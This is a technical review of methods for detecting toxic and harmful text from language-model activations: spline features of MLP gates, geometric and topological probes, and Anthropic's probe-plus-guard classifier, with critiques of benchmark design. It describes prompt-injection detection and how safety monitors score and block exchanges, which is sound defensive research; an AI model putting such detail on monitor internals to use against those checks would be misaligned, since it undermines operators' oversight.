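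The count also depends on whether the threshold is absolute or relative. A follow-up paper, *Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2024), gives the threshold only as 0.1. If 0.1 is an absolute value, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens would add nothing to the count, whereas under the relative rule it would add 50.

Balestriero and colleagues also reported that safety-trained models were more likely to produce toxic text when the intrinsic dimension was higher. But a high value isn't specific to toxicity. In two Llama 3 models, Cosentino and Shekkizhar found that larger increases in intrinsic dimension in the last layer were correlated with more correct answers to maths questions, while increases in the first layer were not informative. Both findings are correlations, and intrinsic dimension also depends on how long a text is and how closely its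 parts are related.

### The MLP as a spline

The second half of the theory concerns the MLP block. A spline is a function made of simple pieces that join without jumps. An MLP with ReLU neurons is a spline whose pieces are affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant:

MLP(x) = A_ω x + b_ω for every x in region ω

Suppose a block has only three neurons, with no constant terms and with key vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). At x = (2, −1) the dot products are 2, −1 and 1, so the first and third neurons are on and the output is 2v₁ + v₃. As long as only those two neurons are on, the output is a single linear map, x₁v₁ + (x₁ + x₂)v₃, where x₁ and x₂ are now the two entries of x. When x₂ rises above zero, the second neuron turns on and adds the term x₂v₂, which starts at zero, so the output changes slope without jumping.

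In general position, n flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. Three lines in a plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The three lines in the example all pass through the origin because there are no constant terms, and they give only six. Two of the eight conceivable on-off patterns can't occur, since the third neuron must be on if the first two are, and off if both of their dot products are negative.

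The six regions are cones with their tips at the origin. Multiplying x by a positive number c multiplies every dot product by c and changes no sign, so x and cx lie in the same region. Llama's MLPs have no constant terms, so their regions are cones too. *LLaMA* (2023) describes how the model rescales the input of every block with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. These constants can be folded into the key vectors. Dividing a vector by a positive number can't move it out of its cone, which helps the theory deal with normalisation.

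Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion that normalisation does not change their description holds only for the partition. The divisor depends on x, so the normalised layer is generally not affine within a region. Su and Liu leave normalisation out of their model for this reason. *HyperMLP* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a positive rescaling preserves the sign patterns but can stop the map from being piecewise linear.

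### How many regions a token can reach

According to a proposition that connects the two halves of the theory, the number of MLP regions that the attention output can reach grows exponentially with the output's intrinsic dimension. The reasoning uses R(n, d), where d is now the dimension of the set that attention can reach. With 500 neurons, a line can cross at most 501 regions, a plane 125,251 and a three-dimensional space 20,833,751. Each extra dimension multiplies the count by roughly n/d, so the count grows extremely fast while d is small and more slowly as d increases.

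These numbers are upper limits, as Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge, and the true number can be far lower. The MLP receives the attention output added to the token's existing vector, so that vector shifts the hexagon from the attention example relative to the regions of the three neurons above. If the vector is (0, 0), the hexagon surrounds the origin and reaches all six cones. If it is (10, 10), every point of the shifted hexagon has both entries at 9 or more, so all three neurons are on everywhere and the hexagon reaches only one region, even though its dimension is still two.

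Cosentino and Shekkizhar tested the idea on a one-layer toy transformer that had to reproduce a sine wave. More heads and a longer context both produced more regions and a closer fit. This supports the direction of the claim in a small case, but it doesn't establish that the growth is exponential in a trained language model or that the extra regions are useful there. They acknowledge that people who know transformers well probably already understood the mathematical ideas implicitly, and present the geometric interpretation as their contribution.

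### Gated units have curved pieces

Llama and Mistral, the models in the toxicity experiments, don't use ReLU neurons. Their MLPs use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u. The coefficient of its value vector is

m = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU is similar to ReLU but smooth, with SiLU(3) ≈ 2.86 and SiLU(−3) ≈ −0.14. When g · x is large and positive, SiLU(g · x) is close to g · x, so the coefficient is close to (g · x)(u · x), which is quadratic in x. For example, if x is a single positive number, g = 2 and u = 3, the coefficient is roughly 6x² once x is large. Doubling x then roughly quadruples the coefficient, rather than doubling it as a linear map would.

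Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, points out that ordinary ReLU MLPs are piecewise linear, while gated ones are piecewise quadratic. This difference affects how well a network can fit a curve. In Queiruga's tests on a function of one variable, doubling the number of neurons cut the error to about a quarter for ordinary MLPs and to about an eighth for gated ones. The networks were small and shallow, and the advantage disappeared on a dataset of Californian house prices.

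Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, but they go too far in calling the affine formula exact for gated units. They argue that SiLU is a ReLU that is on or off with some probability. One can read 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as the probability that the neuron is on, which makes SiLU(z) its average output. But this probability changes continuously with x, so the average is a smooth curve rather than a set of flat pieces. The argument also leaves out the second factor, u · x, which makes the coefficient quadratic.

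The quadratic term has visible effects in Llama-2-7B. Sun and colleagues traced the model's "massive activations", a few enormous entries in the vectors of a few tokens, to MLP blocks near the beginning and end of the network. For these tokens, SiLU behaves almost like the identity, and the affected entries of the output are approximately λ(s · x)², where s is a fixed direction and λ is a large number. They call such a block a "directional quadratic amplifier". An affine approximation would fail badly for those few tokens. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely used gated unit, and Qwen3 is among the models that use it.

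The partition holds despite the objection. Each gate still has a flat boundary where g · x = 0, these boundaries divide the space into cones, and the formula for the number of regions applies to them. We can therefore compute which region a token is in and how far it is from a boundary.

However, a region now determines less about what the MLP does. Suppose two tokens both have g · x = 2 for some neuron, but u · x is 3 for one and −3 for the other. The coefficients are 5.3 and −5.3, so the neuron pushes the two tokens in opposite directions although its gate is open for both. Crossing a boundary also has little effect, because SiLU(0.1) is about 0.05 and SiLU(−0.1) is about −0.05, so a neuron close to its boundary contributes little on either side.

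### On-off patterns in GPT-2

If the map within a region is no longer simple, the spline features are useful only if the on-off pattern is itself informative. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, provides evidence on this from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP and no gated units. Balogh fitted the best linear map from an MLP's inputs to its outputs and measured how far the real output departed from it for each token. A large departure means the MLP's nonlinearity is needed for that token.

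A classifier used eight neurons in the last layer to identify the quarter of tokens with the largest departures. It was 79.2% accurate when given only whether each neuron was on and 78.8% accurate when given the full activations, so reducing the activations to on or off did not reduce accuracy. Neither result is impressive, since always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The full activations did explain more of the variance in the size of the MLP's output, 36% compared with 22% for the on-off pattern.

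A clearer pattern appeared in seven neurons that are usually on. When all seven were on, a particular eighth neuron fired for 0.5% of tokens, and when none were, it fired for 94.7%. Removing the whole MLP raised perplexity by 10.1% in the first case and by 43.3% in the second. None of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of neurons showed a pattern this strong, and an untrained GPT-2 didn't show it at all, so training must have produced it. Switching off the eighth neuron alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it is only an indicator.

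The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 medium or large. But Balogh tested the same neuron numbers there, which belong to unrelated neurons, and left a proper search to later work, so the result is little evidence for or against the pattern in larger models. A small MLP may also have to switch sharply because it has few neurons. Balogh didn't test gated models, and the study doesn't concern toxicity. The study does make it plausible that on-off states carry usable information about a token, especially when one knows which neurons are on.

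### From gates to seven numbers

The spline features use two measurements for each token in each layer. The first is the share of gates that are open, s. The second is the distance d to the nearest boundary. To derive the distance, start at x and move straight towards the boundary of a gate with vector w, which means moving along w itself. The point x − tw lies on the boundary when w · x = t‖w‖², so t = (w · x)/‖w‖². The length of the step is |t| × ‖w‖, which gives

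distance = |w · x| / ‖w‖

The smallest of these distances across all gates is the distance to the edge of the token's region, since a straight path to the nearest boundary can't cross another first.

Suppose the gate vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a text has two tokens with vectors (2, −1) and (−1, −1).

| | Token (2, −1) | Token (−1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dot products with the gates | 2, −1, 1 | −1, −1, −2 |
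| Share of open gates, s | 0.667 | 0 |
| Distances to the boundaries | 2, 1, 0.707 | 1, 1, 1.414 |
| Nearest boundary, d | 0.707 | 1 |

The seven features summarise s and d over the tokens of the text:

| Feature | Definition | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mean of s | 0.333 |
| 2 | Minimum of s | 0 |
| 3 | Maximum of s | 0.667 |
| 4 | Standard deviation of s | 0.471 |
| 5 | Minimum of d | 0.707 |
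| 6 | Mean of d | 0.854 |
| 7 | Standard deviation of d | 0.207 |

The standard deviations divide by the number of tokens minus one, as the published code does. The paper's formulas use the sign of each gate, normally +1 or −1, but the code uses 1 for open and 0 for closed. This difference changes the scale of the first four features but not the information in them.

A text of any length yields 224 features from the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B, or 560 from the 80 layers of Llama-2-70B. The code reads only the gate vectors, not the up vectors, so the objection about quadratic pieces doesn't affect the calculation. The calculation also doesn't use the intrinsic dimension or the theorems about attention, although attention does shape the vectors that reach the gates. Computing the features therefore requires none of the theory except the existence of gate boundaries.

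The compression is severe, as Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge. Features 1 to 4 record how many gates are open but not which ones, so a pattern like the one Balogh found would not change them if the total stayed the same. All seven features ignore the order of the tokens. The distance features also depend on very few neurons. A layer of Llama-2-7B has about 11,000 gates, and a normalised vector has a length of 64. If the gate vectors pointed in random directions, the nearest boundary would typically be only about 0.0001 away, and d would depend only on the gate closest to switching.

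Three of the features also vary with the length of the text. Features 2 and 5 are minimums over the tokens and feature 3 is a maximum, so longer texts tend to have lower values of features 2 and 5 and higher values of feature 3, whatever they are about. A classifier could exploit this if the toxic and non-toxic texts in its training data differed in length. The theory does not imply that an insult opens more gates than a compliment or lies nearer to a boundary, so the classifier has to learn any such difference from labelled examples.

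## What the seven spline features detect

In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, Balestriero and colleagues trained classifiers on the seven spline features of each layer. On Omni-Toxic, their own test set, a linear classifier using the 224 features of Llama-2-7B reached a ROC-AUC of 99.18%, compared with 82.08% for the best of six off-the-shelf text classifiers. The design of the test set probably explains a large part of that gap.

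### Toxic sentences in ordinary documents

The toxic texts in Omni-Toxic are Jigsaw's toxic Wikipedia comments and 20,000 altered documents from the Pile, a large collection of code, court opinions, patents, biomedical abstracts and other text. Balestriero and colleagues altered each document by inserting a random toxic sentence from ToxiGen at a random position. The non-toxic texts include the same 20,000 documents without the insertions and 15,000 general-knowledge questions from the Dolly dataset.

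| Detector | ROC-AUC | Time per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spline features, Llama-2-7B, all layers, linear | 99.18% | 61 ms |
| Spline features, Mistral-7B, all layers, linear | 98.45% | 66 ms |
| Spline features, Llama-2-7B, three layers, random forest | 94.68% | 5 ms |
| Spline features, Mistral-7B, three layers, random forest | 93.73% | 6 ms |
| s-nlp (RoBERTa) | 82.08% | 8 ms |
| ToxRoberta | 79.87% | 17 ms |
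| citizenlab | 78.38% | 5 ms |
| martin-ha | 73.57% | 5 ms |
| nicholasKluge | 73.48% | 8 ms |
| Unitary | 65.20% | 8 ms |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The version in the table uses only the first three of the language model's 32 layers, so the rest don't have to run. That makes it as fast as the fastest off-the-shelf classifiers, although a moderator would still have to load part of a seven-billion-parameter model. If the platform already runs that model on the text, calculating the features adds very little computation.

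Unlike the classifiers it was compared with, the spline classifier was trained on other texts from the same mixture. Several of the others were trained on Jigsaw comments, and ToxRoberta comes from the ToxiGen paper, so their training included some of the same kinds of text. But they were presumably never trained to find one hateful sentence in the middle of a patent. They also use transformers that normally accept at most 512 tokens, while the spline classifier received up to 1,024, so they may never have processed some of the inserted sentences. For a fair comparison, the other classifiers would need to be retrained on the same mixture.

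### Recognising where a text came from

The same features identify a text's source almost perfectly. Balestriero and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell apart seven sources: five parts of the Pile, the Dolly questions and the non-toxic Jigsaw comments. With Llama-2-7B, the ROC-AUC was between 99.3% and 100% for every source. Almost any single feature from the first few layers was enough. This shows that the features are informative, as they argue, but it is also a problem for Omni-Toxic if a text's source predicts its label.

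Many of the labels can be predicted from the text's source alone. The paper's main text lists Jigsaw's non-toxic Wikipedia comments as part of Omni-Toxic, but according to an appendix caption, the headline experiment left them out. Every Wikipedia comment in that experiment was therefore toxic, and every Dolly question was non-toxic.

A program that recognised sources and knew nothing about toxicity could do well on such a set. Suppose that half of the toxic texts are Wikipedia comments and half are altered Pile documents. The program gives all comments a high score, all Pile documents a middling one and all questions a low one. It then ranks the toxic comments above every non-toxic text. It also ranks the altered documents above the questions, which make up 43% of the non-toxic texts, and it ties them with the unaltered documents, which make up the other 57%. Counting each tie as half, the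 ROC-AUC is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × (43% + 57%/2) ≈ 86%

which is higher than the score of any off-the-shelf classifier in the table.

The spline features scored 99.18%, so under the same assumptions they must have ranked altered documents above unaltered ones at least 97% of the time. The classifier may have learned to find toxic sentences, or just sentences that don't belong. A casual remark about an ethnic group is out of place in a computer program or a patent, whether or not it is hateful, and a few unusual tokens can change the minimum and maximum features even in a long document. Inserting harmless ToxiGen sentences into the non-toxic documents would help separate the two explanations.

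In a further test in the appendix, Balestriero and colleagues put the clean Jigsaw comments back, and the linear classifier's ROC-AUC fell to 89.80% with Llama-2-7B and 88.14% with Mistral-7B. For Llama-2-7B, the share of toxic and non-toxic pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.8% to 10.2%. These lower scores are the better estimate of how well the features detect toxicity, because a Wikipedia comment can now have either label, and they are still respectable for seven numbers per layer. The appendix doesn't give the competing methods' scores on this version, so it is unclear whether the spline features would still have been ahead, or by how much.

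Later work measured the same problem in linear probes. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on activations to detect malicious prompts, a category that covers harmful requests and attacks on the model but not toxicity as such. The data came from 18 datasets, six entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUC fell to 91.2% when Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training on the others. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from sparse-autoencoder features of the activations with 96.6% accuracy.

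Mixing the labels within each dataset does not fully solve the problem. Fomin tested probes on five datasets that contained both malicious and benign prompts, and accuracy still dropped by 12.5 points on average when the dataset was new to the probe. Reweighting the samples and removing the directions that identify datasets did not close the gap. *False Sense of Security* (2025) also warns that near-perfect accuracy on familiar datasets can make such probes look more robust than they are. The 89.80% score for spline features comes from familiar sources too, so it could be lower on comments from another website.

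### The Jigsaw challenge

A second experiment avoids the mixture of sources by using only Wikipedia comments, taken from Jigsaw's competition on Kaggle. Entrants scored each comment on six labels, "toxic", "severe toxic", "obscene", "threat", "insult" and "identity hate". The official measure was the average ROC-AUC over the six labels. Balestriero and colleagues fed the spline features to gradient-boosted trees, a classifier in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They report 99.88% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 98.85% for the winning entry.

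The leading entries were complicated. The second-placed team, for example, combined several neural networks and translated comments into German, French and Spanish and back to get more training data. The spline classifier needed none of this, but it used a language model trained on far more text than any model available to the entrants, who competed before large pretrained transformers were common. So the comparison gives little evidence about whether spline features are better than other ways of using Llama's activations.

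The 99.88% score is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. When Balestriero and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only 10% of the training labels, the average score was 86.30%, ranging from 75.81% for threats to 91.49% for severe toxicity. Raising the score from 86.30% to 99.88% means cutting the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 13.7% to 0.12%.

The two experiments differ in their labels, classifiers and test comments. More labels and a better classifier could produce a large improvement, but neither helped much on the version of Omni-Toxic that included clean Jigsaw comments. Using all the labels instead of 10% raised the linear classifier's ROC-AUC by only about one point, from 88.83% to 89.80%, and a random forest with all the labels did slightly worse, at 89.15%. Boosted trees often beat random forests, but seldom by this much.

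Errors in the labels make the 99.88% figure even more surprising. Balestriero and colleagues found comments that their classifier marked as toxic but Jigsaw's raters had labelled clean. Some were plainly abusive, while others were less clear, such as "Duke won the championship. Keep crying, hater." Toxic and non-toxic texts separate less well when the clean Jigsaw comments are included, which the researchers attribute to a large number of such errors.

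If 1% of the comments labelled clean were really toxic, a perfect detector would score each of them above about half of the toxic comments. Its measured ROC-AUC would then be about 99.5%. By the same arithmetic, a score of 99.88% means that at most about one in 400 clean labels is wrong, unless the classifier has learned to reproduce the raters' mistakes. If mislabelling is common enough to lower the Omni-Toxic score to 89.80%, a score of 99.88% should not be possible on comments from the same collection.

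### Few labels and a second model

The case for the features is stronger where labels are scarce. On the harder version of Omni-Toxic, the linear classifier still reached 87.82% with 5% of the training labels, two points below its score with all of them. The random forest's score fell from 89.15% to 71.50%. A linear classifier on 224 features has only 224 weights and a threshold to fit, so it needs few examples. These experiments also used self-training, in which the classifier labels the remaining texts and then trains again on the labels it assigned with the highest confidence. This could help a platform that has to write its own definition of toxicity, since labelling is often the expensive part.

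The Llama-2-7B in these experiments was the chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF, so its activations might have separated toxic from non-toxic text only because of that training. To check, Balestriero and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B, which they treated as a model without RLHF, and its scores were usually within two points of Llama's. What the features detect therefore seems to come mostly from pretraining. Llama-2-70B scored 99.86% on the Jigsaw challenge, so having ten times as many parameters made no visible difference there.

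The mislabelled comments suggest that the classifier could also help find labelling errors. A moderator could sort the comments labelled clean by predicted toxicity and have people check the highest-scoring ones. We can't judge how efficient this would be from five published examples, because they don't show how many comments correctly labelled clean the classifier also flagged.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an independent replication of these results or tested a plain linear probe on Omni-Toxic. Such a probe would use Llama's full vectors of 4,096 numbers, so it would show whether the seven statistics capture something that a direction misses or only summarise the same information. *Redefining Experts*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, provides some support for summarising whole layers. In its experiments on Jigsaw and ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset, features aggregated over a layer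 gave more robust signals of toxicity than single neurons did. But a linear probe also combines all the entries of a vector, so this result doesn't show whether the seven statistics have an advantage over a probe.

### Geometric summaries against linear probes

Later detectors provide a more direct comparison, mostly on harmful prompts. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, reduced the last prompt token's vector in each layer to three numbers. The first is

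‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

where h is the vector and the two μ's are the average vectors of unsafe and safe training prompts. It is positive when h is closer to the safe average. The second number makes the same comparison with the nearest individual prompts of each kind, and the third is the score of a linear probe. They then described how each number develops across the layers, for example how often it is on the unsafe side and how much it changes from layer to layer. This gave 39 features for a prompt, whatever the size of the model.

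The method had an average ROC-AUC of 95.5% across nine models and seven safety benchmarks, including ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. Combining the scores of one linear probe per layer gave 95.4%, and the best single-layer probe gave 94.1%. Using many layers therefore helped a little, but describing their geometry added almost nothing. A moderator would notice a larger advantage over a single layer. With the threshold set to flag 3% of safe prompts, the geometric method caught 7.9 percentage points more of the unsafe ones, and the combined linear probes did about as well.

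This result shows that a geometric detector can beat one linear probe merely because it uses more layers, so combined probes are the right baseline for all 224 spline features. It doesn't show that spline features would only tie with linear probes, because computing these geometric features requires labels and computing spline features doesn't.

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) were more favourable to nonlinear methods. For every token, they subtracted its vector in one layer from its vector in the next, and gave the sequence of differences to an LSTM, a small neural network that processes sequences. They report that the LSTM was better than linear probes at detecting toxicity and at telling a quoted insult from a real one. Simple measurements of the path through the layers, such as its speed and curvature, did not work consistently in their tests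 on reasoning questions, so the learned network seems important.

Damirchi and colleagues' explanation is that the subtraction removes information about the particular words and leaves the model's processing of them. This can be only partly true, because the steps add up to the final vector minus the token's embedding, which an LSTM can compute. An LSTM is also more flexible than a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't show how much looking at steps helps by itself. Sim and Park's version, which used only the last token, scored 94.5% on their benchmarks, slightly below the combined linear probes. That version left out most of the tokens, and the benchmarks mainly concern harmfulness, so Damirchi and colleagues may still be right about quoted insults.

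A third approach measures the "intrinsic dimension" of the cloud formed by all of a prompt's token vectors. The spline work uses the same term for a different quantity, a count of attention weights. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, estimated the cloud's dimension from the distances between neighbouring vectors. In a cloud of dimension d, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^d times as many neighbours. If a token's fourth-nearest neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as its second-nearest, the dimension is about 2, and if it is 1.07 times as far, the dimension is about 10.

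A linear classifier that used one such estimate per layer separated malicious from benign prompts with 90–95% accuracy. But shuffling a text's words also raises the dimension, and the dimension correlates strongly with how poorly the model predicts the text. Viswanathan and colleagues got similar accuracy from the uncertainty of the model's predictions at each layer. The classifier may therefore be detecting unusual text, just as the spline classifier may have been detecting sentences that didn't belong. Reliable estimates need about 500 tokens or more, which rules out most online comments.

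### Persistent homology

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by connecting points at larger and larger distances. For example, the four corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four separate pieces. When the connecting distance passes 1, the sides join the corners into a loop. When it passes 1.41, the diagonals connect opposite corners, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. The method records the distance at which each piece joins another and the distances at which each loop appears and disappears.

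Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, applied this to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model processes. Each point was the last-token vector of one prompt. They drew 64 sets of 4,096 clean prompts and 64 sets of 4,096 poisoned ones, computed up to 41 statistics for each set and trained a logistic regression to tell clean sets from poisoned ones. The regression was 100% accurate in all six models tested. In most of the models, poisoned sets had fewer loops, which lasted longer.

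For comparison, Fay and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the vectors of single prompts from Mistral-7B. In the first layer, logistic regression was 87% accurate and linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate. From the middle layer onwards, both were 100% accurate. Persistent homology was more accurate in the early layers, but it had a much easier task because it classified thousands of prompts at once. If a measurement differs between the two kinds of prompt by a tenth of its standard deviation, it ranks a random pair correctly only about 53% of the time. Averaging over 4,096 prompts shrinks the random variation by a factor of 64, so the same difference becomes 6.4 standard deviations, which is almost impossible to miss.

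The sets also overlapped, because 64 sets of 4,096 require 262,144 prompts of each kind and the whole collection had only about 62,000. Many prompts must therefore have appeared in both training and test sets, which makes perfect accuracy less impressive. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes separate the prompts well, and they value the method mainly for describing how the two groups differ.

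A moderator has to judge one comment at a time, so this procedure would not work as a toxicity filter. *TIPS* (2026) computes persistent homology on the tokens of a single prompt. That would suit a filter better, but *TIPS* uses it to study ill-posed questions. Neither paper tests whether insults change the shape of a text's token cloud.

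## Probes on hidden states compared with separate guard models

A company that runs a chatbot can screen its conversations with a guard model, a second language model that classifies the text, or with a probe on the activations that the chatbot already computes. Probes need far less computation, and Anthropic and Google have built them into commercial systems. However, simple probes often fail on text that differs from their training data, and some mostly detect requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway.

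### Cost, access and coverage

A guard model has to process the whole conversation again. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, write the total delay with one guard for the prompt and another for the answer as

T_prompt guard + T_chatbot + T_answer guard + 2T_network

With a probe, the delay is the larger of T_chatbot and T_probe, because the probe runs while the chatbot is writing. The probe took less than a millisecond, whereas the cited guard models took between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn. The formula somewhat overstates the delay from guards, which can also process an answer in batches as the chatbot writes it. Batching avoids much of the delay, but the company still has to pay for the computation.

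A probe on hidden states needs far less computation than a separate guard model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a linear probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A fairly small guard model, with four billion parameters, needs about eight billion operations, or 21,000 times as many. The difference in memory is similarly large. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, describe a detector called HERALD that stores one direction for each of a model's 32 layers. These directions take up 262 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a guard model with seven billion parameters.

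Guard models need only the text, so the same guard can work with many models, while a probe needs retraining whenever the model is replaced. Moderators can also change what some guards flag by editing the guard's written policy, whereas a probe covers only the kinds of text its training labels covered.

Most of these systems target harmfulness, not toxicity. Anthropic's probe detects help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google's detects help with cyberattacks. Public benchmarks such as BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0 mix hate speech with violence, self-harm and other categories. A toxicity probe would need no more compute than these probes and could use the same methods to combine scores from many tokens, but its accuracy may differ from the reported figures.

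HERALD measures how far the last token's vector extends along a harm direction in each layer, summarises these measurements in seven numbers and gives them to a tiny neural network. With the model OLMo2-7B, it reached an F1 of 98.4% on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 96.9% for the best of four guard models. It scored below the best guard model on ToxicChat (74.6% against 78.9%) and on a moderation dataset from OpenAI (73.1% against 81.5%).

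Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest that stereotypes, sarcasm and other implicit harms align poorly with a single harm direction. The measurement typically became large around layer 7 and rose steadily for jailbreak prompts, while for stereotypes it became large around layer 19 and rose unevenly. But they also suspect their training data contained too little text in the style of the two benchmarks with weaker results, so the gap doesn't prove that toxicity is inherently harder to detect from activations.

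### How Anthropic's probe works

Constitutional Classifiers++ is a system that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its name refers to a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, from which Anthropic generates training examples. The probe produces a score after every token of an exchange, which consists of the user's prompt and Claude's answer so far:

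z_t = w · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the token's activations from all layers, joined into one vector. The logistic function turns z_t into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because each token gets a new score, the system can interrupt an answer before Claude finishes it.

A single odd token can have a high score for no good reason. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the last 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.20. The odd token alone would have given 0.9997. Sixteen tokens in a row that score 2 give a probability of 0.88, so consistent evidence still raises the alarm. In deployment they use an exponential moving average instead:

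s_t = αz_t + (1 − α)s_{t−1}

This has a similar effect, but the system only has to store the previous value of s instead of the last 16 scores.

The training labels create another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them later becomes dangerous. An ordinary loss at every token would push the probability for the shared opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight:

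L = Σ w_t × CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

CE is the cross-entropy, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, z̄_t is the smoothed score, and the second sum runs over all positions s. The temperature τ determines how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and they set it to 1. Suppose an exchange has only three positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4.

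| Label of the exchange | Plain average of the losses | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | 4.0 |

The weighted loss hardly penalises the low scores if they come from the harmless opening of a harmful exchange. If the whole exchange is harmless, the score of 4 is a false alarm and receives nearly all the weight. This matches actual use, where one false alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer.

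On a set of about 7,000 stored exchanges, smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best. Probes on fewer layers did worse than the probe on all layers. At thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the full probe almost matched a guard that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the guard.

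### Combining the probe with a guard

The final system uses the probe on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku-based guard. For those exchanges, the decision depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_guard

If the probe's score is 2 and the guard's is −3, their weighted average is −0.25, so a strongly negative guard score can cancel a false alarm from the probe. This average works better than either detector alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and guard's scores were less correlated than the scores of two guards, which suggests that the probe and the guard make different mistakes.

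The table compares four versions of the system by their cost relative to the oldest version and the share of real queries each refused.

| System | Relative cost | Queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate guards for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One guard for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then larger guard | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard | 3.5 | 0.050% |

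To check the last saving, let the computation needed to run the larger guard on all traffic be 1. In the third system, the small guard uses about a third as much computation and processes everything, while the larger guard processes about 10% of the traffic, for a total of 0.43. The probe uses almost no computation and passes on only 5.5% of the traffic, for a total of about 0.055, or one eighth as much. In *next generation constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to run Claude, compared with 23% for the original 2025 system.

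Adding a probe reduced computation but not refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but their own table shows that guards without a probe had already reached 0.036%. The 0.05% also includes queries that deserved refusal, so false alarms made up at most that share of the traffic.

A toxicity probe would probably not achieve such a low rate, because rude language is more common than questions about nerve agents and raters often disagree about whether it is toxic. A company could use the same arrangement for toxicity, but it would have to send more borderline text to the guard or accept more mistakes.

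### A small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B

Khatri and colleagues tested whether a probe could replace guard models altogether. They fed the last token's vector from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B into a six-layer neural network. They report that this network has 12.6 million parameters, although the layer sizes they list add up to 13.9 million. Either figure is less than 0.2% of Llama's eight billion.

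| Benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | 99.7% | 98.5% | 99.1% |
| BeaverTails | 84.1% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 85.8% | 81.4% | 83.5% |

The 99.1% does not show that the probe can detect jailbreaks, because Khatri and colleagues used about 100,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak and left out the ones that disguise their purpose. They also drew the training and test requests from the same pool, so the probe could rely on any stylistic difference between the harmful and harmless ones.

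On the other two benchmarks, the probe was competitive with much larger guards. WildGuard, which has seven billion parameters, scored 84.4% on BeaverTails and 81.9% on AEGIS 2.0, and Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3% on AEGIS 2.0. Khatri and colleagues took these figures from other papers instead of running the guards themselves. Their probe was also trained on each benchmark's own examples, which is a large advantage when benchmarks use different definitions of unsafe text.

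They conclude that Llama's activations hold safety information in "linearly separable form". A six-layer network can find curved boundaries, so its success doesn't show that the information is linearly separable. They would have to show that a linear probe does about as well.

### Why false-alarm rates have to match

A probe can have a high F1 score and still raise many false alarms. If half the test prompts in AEGIS 2.0 are harmful, the precision and recall in the table imply that the probe flagged about 13% of the harmless prompts. On a service where only one prompt in 100 is harmful, the probe would raise about 16 false alarms for every harmful prompt it caught. The 99% for spline features is a ROC-AUC, which doesn't give the number of false alarms either.

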